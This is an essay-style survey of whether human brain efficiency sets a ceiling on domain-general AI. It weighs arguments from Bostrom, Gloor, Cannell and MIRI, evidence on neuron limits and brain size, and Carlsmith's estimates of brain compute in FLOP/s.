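# Could the human brain's efficiency set a limit for general AI?

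## The question and the argument that machines escape the brain's limits

Domain-general AI is an artificial system that can learn and reason across virtually all subjects, unlike a program for a single task such as chess. How capable such a system could become is an open question in AI research and philosophy. Many writers expect it to go well beyond the most capable people. Others suspect that it would level off near human ability, either because further progress would need more computing than anyone can supply, or because the brain's methods are already close to the best possible.

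The question comes in two forms. The first is whether machines can match the brain's efficiency, doing what a person does with similar amounts of energy, calculation, time or data. Current machines are far behind on energy. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) puts the brain's consumption at about 20 watts and rates it orders of magnitude more efficient than today's AI (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). The outlook for machines is better on calculation. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* defends the brain's computation as a good upper bound on what a human-level system needs, since the brain is a working example of one.

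The other form of the question asks whether machines can surpass the brain. A machine could surpass it in ability without surpassing it in efficiency, as long as the resources it needs don't run short. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. If its chips and programs were ten thousand times less efficient than nerve tissue, it would still do the work of 500 brains. Its methods would determine whether that amounted to one mind better than any person or only 500 ordinary ones.

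### Neurons, computing and learning

A neuron is a nerve cell that sends brief electrical pulses along a fibre to other cells. The human brain has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons. A synapse is the junction where a pulse from one neuron affects the next. Jacob Cannell argues in detail in his essay *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is close to optimal, and he uses a figure of about 200 trillion synapses. He counts the arrival of one pulse at one synapse, called a synaptic operation, as roughly one multiplication, or at most a handful.

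Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. Its usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second.

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for getting from an input to a result, and two algorithms can need very different amounts of computation to reach the same result. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions. Multiplying 1,000 by 1,001 and halving the product gives the same answer in two operations.

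Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, large collections of adjustable numbers loosely modelled on synapses. Training a network means using data to adjust those numbers so that its outputs improve. Running it means using the trained network to answer a question or choose a move. Developers can train a network once and then run as many copies as their hardware allows, whereas a person cannot copy what they have learned directly into another brain.

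### The argument in four premises

1. Limits of size, energy, neuron speed and evolutionary history shaped human ability, and machines do not share those limits.
2. Machines can have more computing than a brain has, or faster computing.
3. Methods exist that get more out of the same compute, data or evidence.
4. Gains of these kinds improve results across domains.

Conclusion: the human level is no natural stopping point for domain-general AI.

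Lukas Gloor gave an influential version of this argument in a chapter headed "Humans are not at peak intelligence", part of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which he updated in 2019. Natural selection favoured the copying of genes, not intelligence as such, so Gloor thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had produced the most efficient way to build a thinking system. He compares intelligence with speed and sight. A peregrine falcon reaches 240 miles an hour and a modern rocket over 36,000, and the Hubble telescope far outperforms an eagle's eye. But a rocket beats a falcon by burning enormous amounts of fuel, so the comparison shows that a machine can outperform an animal, not which of the two gets more from each unit of energy.

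The limits in premise 1 are easiest to see in the size of the brain. A larger head makes birth more dangerous, and neural tissue uses a lot of energy. Enlarging a brain made of neurons also slows it down. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. Computers don't face these limits in the same way. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with risks from advanced AI, notes that an AI can sometimes be given ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. It also acknowledges that machines are currently far less energy efficient than brains.

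The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known list of machine advantages in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints it. The list has five hardware advantages and five software advantages.

| Type | Advantage | Brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Speed of elements | Neurons peak at about 200 pulses a second | About 2 billion cycles a second |
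| Hardware | Internal communication | Up to 120 metres a second | Light signals at 300 million metres a second |
| Hardware | Number of elements | Skull size and metabolism cap the count | Warehouse-sized, with room to extend |
| Hardware | Storage | Working memory holds four or five chunks | Much larger working and long-term memory |
| Hardware | Reliability, lifespan, sensors | Noisy cells; fatigue in hours, decay in decades | More reliable parts; millions of possible sensors |
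| Software | Editability | Experiments on living tissue are hard | Developers can vary settings freely |
| Software | Duplicability | Each newborn starts from nothing | Exact copies in a short time |
| Software | Goal coordination | Groups rarely share one purpose | Copies can share a goal |
| Software | Memory sharing | Years of teaching | Exchange of files, given a common format |
| Software | New modules and algorithms | Built-in circuits for vision, language, social life | Possible circuits for engineering or programming |

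Signal speed limits how large a system can be. Suppose that any two parts must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within ten milliseconds. They can be at most 60 centimetres apart if signals travel at 120 metres a second, but 1,500 kilometres apart if signals travel at the speed of light. The brain also has to work in parallel because its neurons are slow. Bostrom estimates that anything it does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred sequential operations.

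The storage entry is less certain. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, less than a cheap smartphone. Cannell multiplies 200 trillion synapses by about five bits each and gets a quadrillion bits, a million times as much. The estimates probably differ because the first covers what a person ends up remembering and the second covers what the tissue could physically hold. Even if the higher figure is right, a machine can have more memory than a brain, but it would need a rack of drives.

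*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a rough estimate of how much faster than a person a machine could think. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times. If reproducing the effect of one neural pulse took a thousand transistor steps in a row, the machine would still run human-style thought 10,000 times faster than a person. The estimate leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire, for which its authors know of no agreed figure. It also leaves out energy, and Cannell thinks a slow clock is the efficient choice given the brain's small energy supply.

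Premise 2 holds if hardware can grow. In a paper on the advantages of digital minds, Kaj Sotala starts from the smallest machine that would match a human brain in processing and memory, and counts every resource beyond that as an advantage. Even Cannell, who thinks the brain leaves little room for improvement in energy efficiency, expects future hardware to support up to a trillion brain-scale agents on roughly today's world power supply.

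The argument needs premise 3 because more hardware does not by itself produce better thinking. MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015) separates faster reasoners from reasoners that use the same computing more effectively, and predicts that both are possible. It gives no measurements to support the second prediction. Bostrom offers a reason to expect the second kind. People find seeing easy and textbook geometry hard, although seeing takes far more computation, because the brain has dedicated circuits for vision and none for geometry. A system with circuits of that quality for engineering or programming would not have to work through such problems slowly. Gloor points to John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory, whose brain was nowhere near twice the normal size. His case is good evidence that an ordinary brain does not get the most out of its tissue, but it does not show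 how far a system could surpass him.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which has the least support. The usual example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go only by playing against itself. By MIRI's account, it went from no knowledge of the game to well beyond any human player in three days. But Go has fixed rules and gives an immediate result for every game, and most subjects have neither. One objection is that faster thinkers would just spend more of their time waiting for laboratory results. MIRI replies that many experiments can themselves be sped up, and that a team running at a thousand times normal speed would invent better tools along the way. That is plausible for software and some of chemistry, but much less so for a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

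### Which ceiling?

Someone who denies the conclusion might have any of four ceilings in mind, and different evidence bears on each.

The laws of physics set a ceiling on computing efficiency. The Landauer limit, for instance, is the least energy a device must release as heat when it erases one bit of information at a given temperature. Current hardware is far from limits on that scale, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*. Hardware may reach a lower, practical ceiling first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that even an optimal silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows.

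The idea of an evolutionary ceiling is that natural selection has already found roughly the best design. For example, *Less is More* (2025) hypothesizes that tight energy limits, a short lifespan and the pressure to survive together produced the brain's economical way of computing. If that is right, the brain is a good solution for a creature on a small energy budget, but it may not be a good one for a machine that can draw far more power.

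A third limit comes from mathematics. Some problems are intractable, meaning that they can be solved in principle, but the time required grows too fast with the size of the problem. This limit applies to both brains and computers, so anyone who relies on it to object still has to explain why it would stop machines at the human level in particular.

Finally, the task ceiling is the best result that any reasoner could achieve on a given task. In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned the game can force a draw against any opponent, and a superhuman player could not guarantee a better result.

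Defenders of the argument accept that AI's abilities have limits. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an optimal reasoner would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and progress might also stall earlier because of flaws in the AI that starts it. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, finds limits to prediction but still expects that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence. The two sides disagree about how close the lowest relevant limit is to human ability.

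The answer may differ from one resource to another. Cannell lists six measures of efficiency for a learning machine:

- energy, in operations per joule;
- space, in operations per unit of area or volume;
- speed, as the delay on important learned tasks;
- circuit efficiency, meaning the size and number of steps needed for basic low-level tasks;
- data, as the number of observations needed to reach a given level;
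- software, meaning how well the learned algorithms suit important tasks.

He argues that the brain does well on the first five and leaves software out of his analysis. In a footnote, he excludes the methods people use to discover physical theories, design learning algorithms or invest rationally, which he says are still changing quickly with culture. He also restricts his claim about circuits to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision, and grants that the brain is probably inefficient at multiplying large numbers. So even if all his calculations are correct, they do not address most of premise 3. His main concern is how much machines could still improve once they equal the brain, which affects how fast they would then advance.

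### Two senses of intelligence

The conclusion also depends on what "intelligence" means. Shane Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed dozens of definitions and condensed them into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formal version is a weighted sum,

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, μ runs over all computable environments, V is the agent's expected success in each, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more: one that needs a program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. K is not computable, so nobody can apply the formula directly as a test. The weighting has critics too. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence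 and good decisions but rejects the preference for simple hypotheses behind the weights.

Legg and Hutter leave efficiency out of their definition of intelligence. They observe that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent because its brain was smaller. They still regard intelligence per unit of computing as a key goal of AI research.

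Gloor adopts their definition, and Magnus Vinding objects to it in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks the argument uses "intelligence" to mean sometimes cognitive ability and sometimes the ability to achieve goals in general. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would be no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. Many of those machines already run at 15 to 40 percent of their maximum physical efficiency, so even brilliant engineers could double their efficiency only once or twice. People achieve goals through tools, institutions and accumulated knowledge as much as through thinking. Vinding doesn't disagree with Gloor about cognitive ability alone, since computers already far outperform people at many mental tasks.

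The objection is sound, and it applies mainly to premise 4, where "results" can mean either better answers or changes in the world. From here on, "intelligence" means how well a system learns, predicts, reasons and solves problems across subjects. "Human level" is a loose standard, because a system can be far better than people in one subject and worse in another. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets a much higher bar for superintelligence, which it defines as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. The argument above needs only the weaker claim that machines can outperform the most capable individuals in most subjects.

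## What evolution optimised in the human brain

Premise 1 says that biological limits shaped human ability and that machines do not share those limits. Almost everyone accepts that the limits exist, but people disagree about how far short of the best possible design they left the brain. If evolution made the brain only good enough to raise children in a band of foragers, a designer with other aims should be able to do much better. The brain will be harder to beat if evolution pushed nerve cells close to what physics allows.

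### The case for a local optimum

Evolution changes animals in small steps, and most of those steps have to produce animals that can survive and reproduce. A lineage can't go through ten thousand generations with a worse brain to reach a better one. This process therefore usually ends at a local optimum, a design that no small change would improve, even though a very different design might be better.

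Gloor argues in his article for the Center on Long-Term Risk that evolution can reach only local optima. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011), the developmental neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert makes the related point that engineers who reach the limits of one kind of chip can start again with another, while evolution has to keep using parts that are half a billion years old.

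Evolution also selected for reproductive success rather than for reasoning itself. Gloor gives the example that people are good at sensing which politician has more confident body language but poor at working out whose policies would turn out better.

Brains also use a lot of energy. The human brain makes up 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 percent of the calories a person burns at rest, and 65 percent in newborns. The neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues estimated that demanding mental tasks take only 5 percent more energy than rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025). An animal therefore has to supply energy to a large brain all day, whether or not it has anything difficult to think about.

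Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans have 20 to 40 billion neurons, and they may have to forage for up to eight hours a day, according to a Scientific American article revised in 2015. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist who counts brain cells, thinks diet limits ape brains, and that humans got past this limit only because cooking, which began about 1.5 million years ago, let them extract more calories from the same food. The timing fits, but dates that far back are rough.

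The best-known proposed limit is the birth canal. According to the obstetric hypothesis, walking upright requires a narrow pelvis, which restricts the size of a baby's head. Gloor thinks that bigger heads at birth would probably have killed too many mothers for the extra intelligence to be worth it. Some anthropologists instead think that pregnancy ends when the fetus needs more energy than the mother's metabolism can supply, and some doubt that a wider pelvis would make walking much harder. The human brain also grows mostly after birth, so a limit on the size of the newborn's head doesn't necessarily limit the size of the adult's brain. Premise 1 would be only slightly weaker if the obstetric hypothesis were wrong, because a limit on the mother's energy supply would be just as irrelevant to a computer.

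The abilities behind science and mathematics have had the least time to improve. Nobody knows when language began, but it is very recent compared with neurons, which first evolved about 600 million years ago. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, or roughly 200 generations, so selection can't have done much to suit brains to algebra. The tissue that does the algebra may be much older, though, and language may be a new use for well-tested circuits. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* finds that the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about as many neurons as expected for a primate with a brain that size.

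In a passage that Gloor quotes, Bostrom goes further and suggests thinking of humans as "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", a position they hold because they got there first. The reasoning is that brains improved over millions of years while technology took off within a few thousand, so the first species to cross that threshold would be building cities long before evolution could make it much smarter.

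The argument that humans are close to the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation is a good one against the idea that we must be near the maximum, but it has two weaknesses. First, people with brains about the size of ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. Civilisation must have needed something besides ability, perhaps a stable climate or enough accumulated know-how, so humans could be some way above the minimum. Second, a species at the minimum could still be close to the maximum, if brains made of neurons can't get much better than that.

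### How close neurons are to their own limits

Evolution has had half a billion years to refine brains, and there are signs that it has converged on similar designs. *Why a Bigger Brain?*, a chapter by the neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, compares the brains of mice and flies. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly. Yet in both animals the neurons form clusters, their axons (the long fibres that carry signals) run together in cables, and specialised structures handle the same broad tasks, such as storing patterns and generating movements. Sterling and Laughlin argue that designs that have lasted so long at such different scales are "neither arbitrary nor accidental". Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist, told Scientific American that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals all have the same basic circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events. Biologists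 usually take such convergence as a sign that a solution leaves little room for improvement.

Calculations about brain cells support the idea. If selection favoured a more capable brain, it could add neurons, speed up their signals or pack them more tightly.

Adding neurons makes the wiring longer. In most mammals, the neurons of larger brains are themselves larger and sit further apart, so signals take longer to arrive. The number of connections per neuron also can't keep pace with the size of the brain. A cow has about 100 times as many neurons as a mouse, but far too little room to connect them as thoroughly. Large brains compensate by grouping neurons with similar jobs into modules, with few long connections between them. Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist, thinks that the many specialised areas of large brains, which researchers long took for a mark of intelligence, mostly save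 wiring. Even with these savings, the volume of axons grows faster than the volume of the cell bodies that do the computing.

Faster signals need thicker axons. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but raises the speed of its pulses by only about 40 percent, so doubling the speed would take about four times the width and four times the energy. Thicker axons also take up more space. If the axons that connect the brain's two halves thickened enough to cancel the extra delay in a larger brain, they would push the halves further apart and wipe out the gain.

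Sending more pulses down an axon takes disproportionately more space and energy. In *Why a Bigger Brain?*, Sterling and Laughlin report that an axon's diameter rises in proportion to its firing rate, so doubling the rate quadruples the axon's volume. The density of mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, stays about the same, so energy use quadruples too. Each pulse also carries less information as pulses become more frequent. These findings lead them to three rules for an efficient brain: send only what is needed, send it at the lowest acceptable rate, and keep the wires short.

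The remaining option is smaller neurons, which would sit closer together, but noise limits how small they can be. A neuron produces its pulses by opening ion channels, protein valves that let charged atoms through its membrane. The channels are so small that random heat motion can flip them open or shut. Stiffer channels would be more reliable but take more energy to operate. Neurons get round this by having many channels, so that a pulse starts only when enough open together. A thinner axon has room for fewer channels. Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become unusable at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, because one channel opening by accident can set off a pulse. The thinnest axons in the brain probably misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second.

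Together, these results make it unlikely that small changes could give an animal much faster or much denser neurons, but they don't establish a fixed limit. Laughlin doubts that there is one, and expects diminishing returns from further improvements.

Primate evolution is another reason for caution about treating the human brain's efficiency as a limit. In 2007 the neuroscientist Jon Kaas and his colleagues compared brain cells across primate species and found that most cortical neurons hardly grow as primate brains get bigger. Doubling the mass of a monkey's brain roughly doubles its number of neurons, whereas doubling a rodent's adds only 60 percent. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. A biologist who knew only rodents might have concluded that all brains must scale this way. Primates avoided this constraint with the same basic parts, and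 it would be rash to assume that there is no other way to avoid it.

### Did large brains level off?

Primates, whales and elephants evolved large brains independently, and Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that all three reached similar sizes, along with lifespans of 40 years or more. If brain size stopped increasing at about the same point in such different animals, the cause might be neurons themselves rather than birth canals or food supply.

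He puts the number of cortical neurons at about 20 billion in humans, 6 billion in elephants and 37 billion in the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues found a matching pilot whale figure using microscope samples of tissue in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014), and concluded that the animal has more cortical neurons than a human.

A newer count casts doubt on it. Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, turned half of one whale's brain into a liquid, stained the cell nuclei, counted them in small samples and doubled the result. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons, compared with the 12.8 billion that an earlier study had estimated from microscope samples. Based on their previous work on hoofed animals, the whales' closest relatives, they predict that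 the pilot whale has only about 3 billion.

Human neuron counts are also less certain than they look. The usual figure of 86 billion for the whole brain comes from four brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) found only one other study, of five brains, and puts the plausible range for the average at 61 to 99 billion.

| Animal | Neurons in the cortex | Neurons in the whole brain |
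|---|---|---|
| Human | About 16 billion | 61 to 99 billion |
| Minke whale | 3.2 billion (earlier estimate 12.8 billion) | 57 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 37 billion by sampling; about 3 billion predicted | Unknown |
| Elephant | About 6 billion | About 250 billion |

Cannell's point holds only loosely. The whole-brain neuron totals are within a factor of about four of one another, which counts as similar in an argument about orders of magnitude. But nearly all the neurons in the minke whale and the elephant are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. If the new whale count is right, humans have about five times as many cortical neurons as minke whales, in a brain half the weight. In that case, whales and elephants evolved cortices with far fewer neurons than ours, so their size can't show that the human cortex is the largest possible.

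The new count also has a weakness, because it comes from a single minke whale. Minke whales filter their food from the water, and pilot whales belong to a different branch, the toothed whales. Nobody will know which pilot whale figure is right until someone applies the newer method to pilot whales.

Even three clear cases of levelling off wouldn't reveal the cause. Large, long-lived mammals all have to feed their brains and carry them around, so a limit set by their bodies would look much like one set by their neurons. Among primates, at least, larger brains still seem to bring benefits. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* compared species on a short-term memory test and found that performance had evolved along with total brain size. This suggests that the burden of feeding and carrying a larger brain, more than a lack of benefit, stopped primate brains from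 growing.

### Limits on neurons and limits on machines

Even if the case for neurons is entirely correct and no animal could ever have a much better brain than a human, it would not follow, without further argument, that machines have the same limit. Neurons live on food and grow inside a body. A computer's size is not limited by the width of a pelvis, and its owner can buy more electricity. Its signals don't travel along membranes, so the rule that links speed to axon width does not apply to them.

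Some of the brain's problems also occur in engineering. Noise is a problem for transistors once they shrink to about 10 nanometres, when a single boron atom more or less can make them behave unpredictably, according to Scientific American. Longer wires delay signals in a warehouse full of chips, as longer nerve fibres do in an elephant. Heat and the energy used by each operation constrain every computing device. Machines will therefore also run into diminishing returns, but there is no reason why this should happen at the level of human ability.

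An engineer limited to 20 watts might well design something like a brain, but few engineers face that limit. A single limit is enough to let machines surpass brains if it restricts brains much more than machines, and energy supply looks like such a limit.

Premise 1 therefore removes one reason to expect progress to stop at the human level. It doesn't show that better methods exist, which is the subject of premise 3.

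### Differences between people

Comparing people is a more direct test, because their brains have the same kind of parts and run on about the same power. People with equal amounts of brain tissue can differ considerably in ability, and von Neumann is the usual example of someone exceptional. This suggests that the human brain isn't already getting nearly everything it could out of its tissue.

Studies of brain volume support the general point. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 independent samples, totalling more than 26,000 people, and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Because researchers disagree about which studies to include and how to analyse them, the team also ran the calculation in many different ways, and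 the results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. A small early brain-scanning study had overestimated the correlation at 0.51.

The results from two large single samples fall on either side of the combined estimate. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* gives 0.276 for 18,426 participants in UK Biobank, a British health study, and *Inferring neurocognition using artificial intelligence on brain MRIs* cites 0.19 for 13,608 adults.

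A correlation of 0.24 means that differences in brain volume account for about 6 percent of the variation in IQ scores. Better tests raise the correlation, to 0.39 in one analysis, which still leaves about 85 percent of the variation unexplained. IQ scores have a standard deviation, a measure of their typical spread, of 15 points, and at a correlation of 0.24 it would still be about 14.6 points among people with the same brain volume. Men's brains are substantially larger than women's on average, yet there is little or no difference in their average scores.

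Some of the rest may come from how the brain is wired. Scientific American describes a 2009 study in which people whose brain areas communicated through fewer intermediate areas tended to have higher IQs. In another study, of only 29 people, those with the most direct and fastest communication had the best working memory. Cruder features explain less. Lewis, Imani and Tohka (2024), in *Intelligence and cortical morphometry*, found that the thickness of the cortex did not reliably improve predictions of IQ that already used brain volume.

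Some of the unexplained variation may come from differences in the number of neurons rather than better use of the same hardware, because brains of equal volume can contain different numbers of neurons. Among the five brains for which Goriely had both weight and neuron count, one weighing 1,014 grams contained about 72 billion neurons and one weighing 1,386 grams only 62 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies of the cortex, and in each of them the highest neuron count was at least double the lowest. Scores also depend on schooling, health and how the person felt on the day of the test.

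Von Neumann is even weaker evidence than the averages. People cite him because of his achievements, so choosing him as an example also selects for everything that contributed to them, including luck. He was the son of a wealthy Budapest banker, had private tutors as a child, and worked at a time when one person could still found game theory. Someone with the same brain in a village without a school would have left no record. We therefore can't tell from his career how much was due to his brain and how much to his education and his times.

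Some people reason far better than average with brains of ordinary size and energy consumption, and part of the difference is probably in how their brains are organised. Selection may not have made everyone this able because the genes responsible do harm elsewhere in the body, or because exceptional reasoning never led to many more children. The ability may also depend on a rare combination of genes, which reproduction breaks up in the next generation. All three explanations fit premise 1. The third also suggests an advantage for machines, since a developer who finds a rare good combination can copy it exactly.

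## How much the brain computes, and how fast machines can do it

Premise 2 is that machines can compute more than a brain can, or compute faster. Testing it requires an estimate of how much the brain computes, which nobody can measure directly. Carlsmith (2020) collected the evidence in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with an interest in AI risk. His training is in philosophy, so he consulted more than 30 experts, and he describes his figures as rough calculations in a science far from settled.

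He asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any mental task a human brain can do. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. A builder can learn from the count how many bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, we can't find the minimum computing that human-level thinking requires by studying the brain.

The numbers are easiest to compare in scientific notation, where 1e15 means a 1 followed by 15 zeros.

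### Counting signals at synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method. It counts the signals that arrive at synapses each second and assigns each one a cost in FLOP:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × average firing rate × FLOP per signal

Low estimate: 1e14 × 0.1 × 1 = 1e13

High estimate: 1e15 × 1 × 100 = 1e17

The number of synapses is uncertain because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death.

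The average firing rate is far below the peak of about 200 pulses a second in Bostrom's list. Pulses use energy, and the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 per neuron per second would take more than the whole brain normally consumes. He estimated an average of 0.16 a second for the cortex. Electrode recordings often give higher rates, but they tend to pick up the most active cells. Many older estimates were based on 10 or even 100 pulses a second, which Carlsmith thinks is too high.

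The number of operations a computer needs to simulate a signal depends on how much of the synapse's behaviour matters. In the simplest model, a pulse raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by a fixed amount, which takes one addition. A more detailed model also follows the effect as it rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. One engineer allots 40 FLOP for this. Carlsmith allows up to 100.

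Each neuron also has to combine its inputs and either fire or not. Carlsmith's range allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this. The upper figure is enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic model of how charged atoms flow through a neuron's membrane. He expects many neuroscientists to consider that more detail than necessary. He is less sure how much computation learning takes, but thinks it probably fits in the same range. He doubts that the brain's other signals, such as slow chemical ones, would add much.

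He concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 1e21 is needed. He finds the arguments for a lower figure more persuasive than those for a higher one. For example, neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so a machine may not need to model every one. But he warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

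Cannell's estimate is similar. In *Brain Efficiency*, he estimates that each of the brain's 200 trillion synapses handles a signal about once every two seconds. That makes 1e14 synaptic operations a second, or up to 1e15 FLOP/s if each takes ten FLOP. The agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because both estimates come from multiplying the number of synapses by firing rates. If that method leaves out something important, both are too low.

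### Could one neuron be a whole network?

The main argument for a much higher figure is that neurons do more than add up their inputs. They receive most signals on dendrites, branching fibres that can produce their own electrical spikes. In a 2015 blog post, Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, argued that this makes a single neuron comparable to a small convolutional network, the type of artificial network that made computers good at recognising images. He estimated the brain's computation at about 1e21 FLOP/s and called this a lower bound because he had left out gene regulation, protein signalling and much else. He concluded that a technological singularity, in which AI rapidly surpasses human intelligence, was unlikely this century.

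Almost all the computing in Dettmers's estimate takes place in the cerebellum, where about 100 million Purkinje cells have around 100,000 synapses each. Yet he assigns almost all the brain's important functions to the cerebrum, the large upper part that includes the cortex. Even if his total is right, a machine might reason well without most of that computing. He also puts most neurons' firing rates at 50 to 1,000 times a second, which is hard to reconcile with Lennie's energy calculation.

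Beniaguev and colleagues supplied better evidence in 2020 by training a deep network to predict, to the millisecond, when a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron would fire. The network needed seven layers with 128 channels each. When they removed the currents through NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network does about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each simulated millisecond, or 2e10 FLOP/s. Running one such network for each of 1e11 neurons would take 2e21 FLOP/s, two million times his central estimate.

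He doubts this figure for three reasons. The computation needed to predict something doesn't measure the useful work it does. Forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, even though a hurricane can't do the work of one. The network also had to match the cell's voltage and the exact timing of its pulses, which may be far more precision than thinking requires. And Beniaguev's team themselves expected a smaller network could do the same job.

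*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a model that fits the detailed simulation with a few thousand adjustable numbers, where earlier models had needed millions. If it has 5,000 and uses each once a millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, it would need 1e7 FLOP/s per neuron, or 1e18 for the brain. That is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, but 2,000 times less than the seven-layer network implies. The model's designers caution that its required size depends on how close the fit must be.

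These figures may be too low for the human brain, because its neurons seem to be unusually complex. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that deep networks of a given size imitate human neurons less accurately than they imitate rat neurons. Human cells have larger and more complex dendrites and respond more steeply through their NMDA receptors. The comparison doesn't measure how much extra computing this complexity would require.

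There is also an argument that dendrites can't add very much computation. In Carlsmith's example, a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and passes the sum through one nonlinear function, such as a threshold. This takes about 1,010 FLOP if the function takes ten. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own function, raises the total only to 1,120. Dendrites form a tree, so a neuron can't have more such functions than inputs, and the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

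This limit is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the computer handles every input at every step. Carlsmith's main estimate is so low partly because it counts computation only for synapses that receive a signal. If the branches need updating every millisecond but signals arrive only occasionally, a hundred branches could multiply the computation needed for a neuron by a hundred.

Even if real neurons are very complex, a machine need not use equally complex units. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) tests networks with units of varying complexity and finds a trade-off between the number of units and their complexity when the number of parameters is fixed. An animal has to fit all its wiring into a skull, so the best balance for it may not be the best one for a computer.

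### Three other estimates

Carlsmith also considered three methods that don't start from the computation each signal requires. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, at least roughly, and scales up that computation to the whole brain. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated that 1e9 calculations a second could do the work of the retina, assuming that it detects edges and motion. The retina does more than that, including anticipating movement, and deep networks that predict its output need about 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s. Scaling up to the whole brain multiplies either figure by 1,000 to 1,000,000, depending on whether the comparison uses weight, neurons, synapses or energy use.

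Carlsmith also compares the brain with EfficientNet-B2, a network that classifies pictures. The network uses about 1e9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second. He then has to guess how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computing the network would need to see as well as a person, and he calls these guesses "very made-up".

The limit method starts from the brain's energy use. An ideal computer running on the same 20 watts could do at most about 7e21 ordinary FLOP/s. Matching the brain could take more than that, because the brain's operations may be nothing like FLOPs.

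The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. AI Impacts treated each signal at a synapse as one step in a standard test of supercomputer communication, then used the usual ratio between communication and arithmetic in supercomputers to convert the result into arithmetic speed. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a looser comparison and found that the brain seemed to communicate no better than a V100, a chip that does about 1e14 FLOP/s.

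| Method | Estimate for the whole brain, in FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Signals at synapses | 1e13 to 1e17 |
| Retina, edges and motion only | 1e12 to 1e15 |
| Retina, deep networks | 1e16 to 1e20 |
| Visual cortex | 1e13 to 3e17 |
| Energy limit | At most 1e19 to 7e21, depending on the type of operation |
| Communication | From 1e14 or less up to 3e17 |

Every range in the table except the energy limit overlaps with 1e13 to 1e17. The ranges are so wide that this is only weak support, but it makes a requirement as high as 1e21 look less likely.

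### Arithmetic, memory and bandwidth

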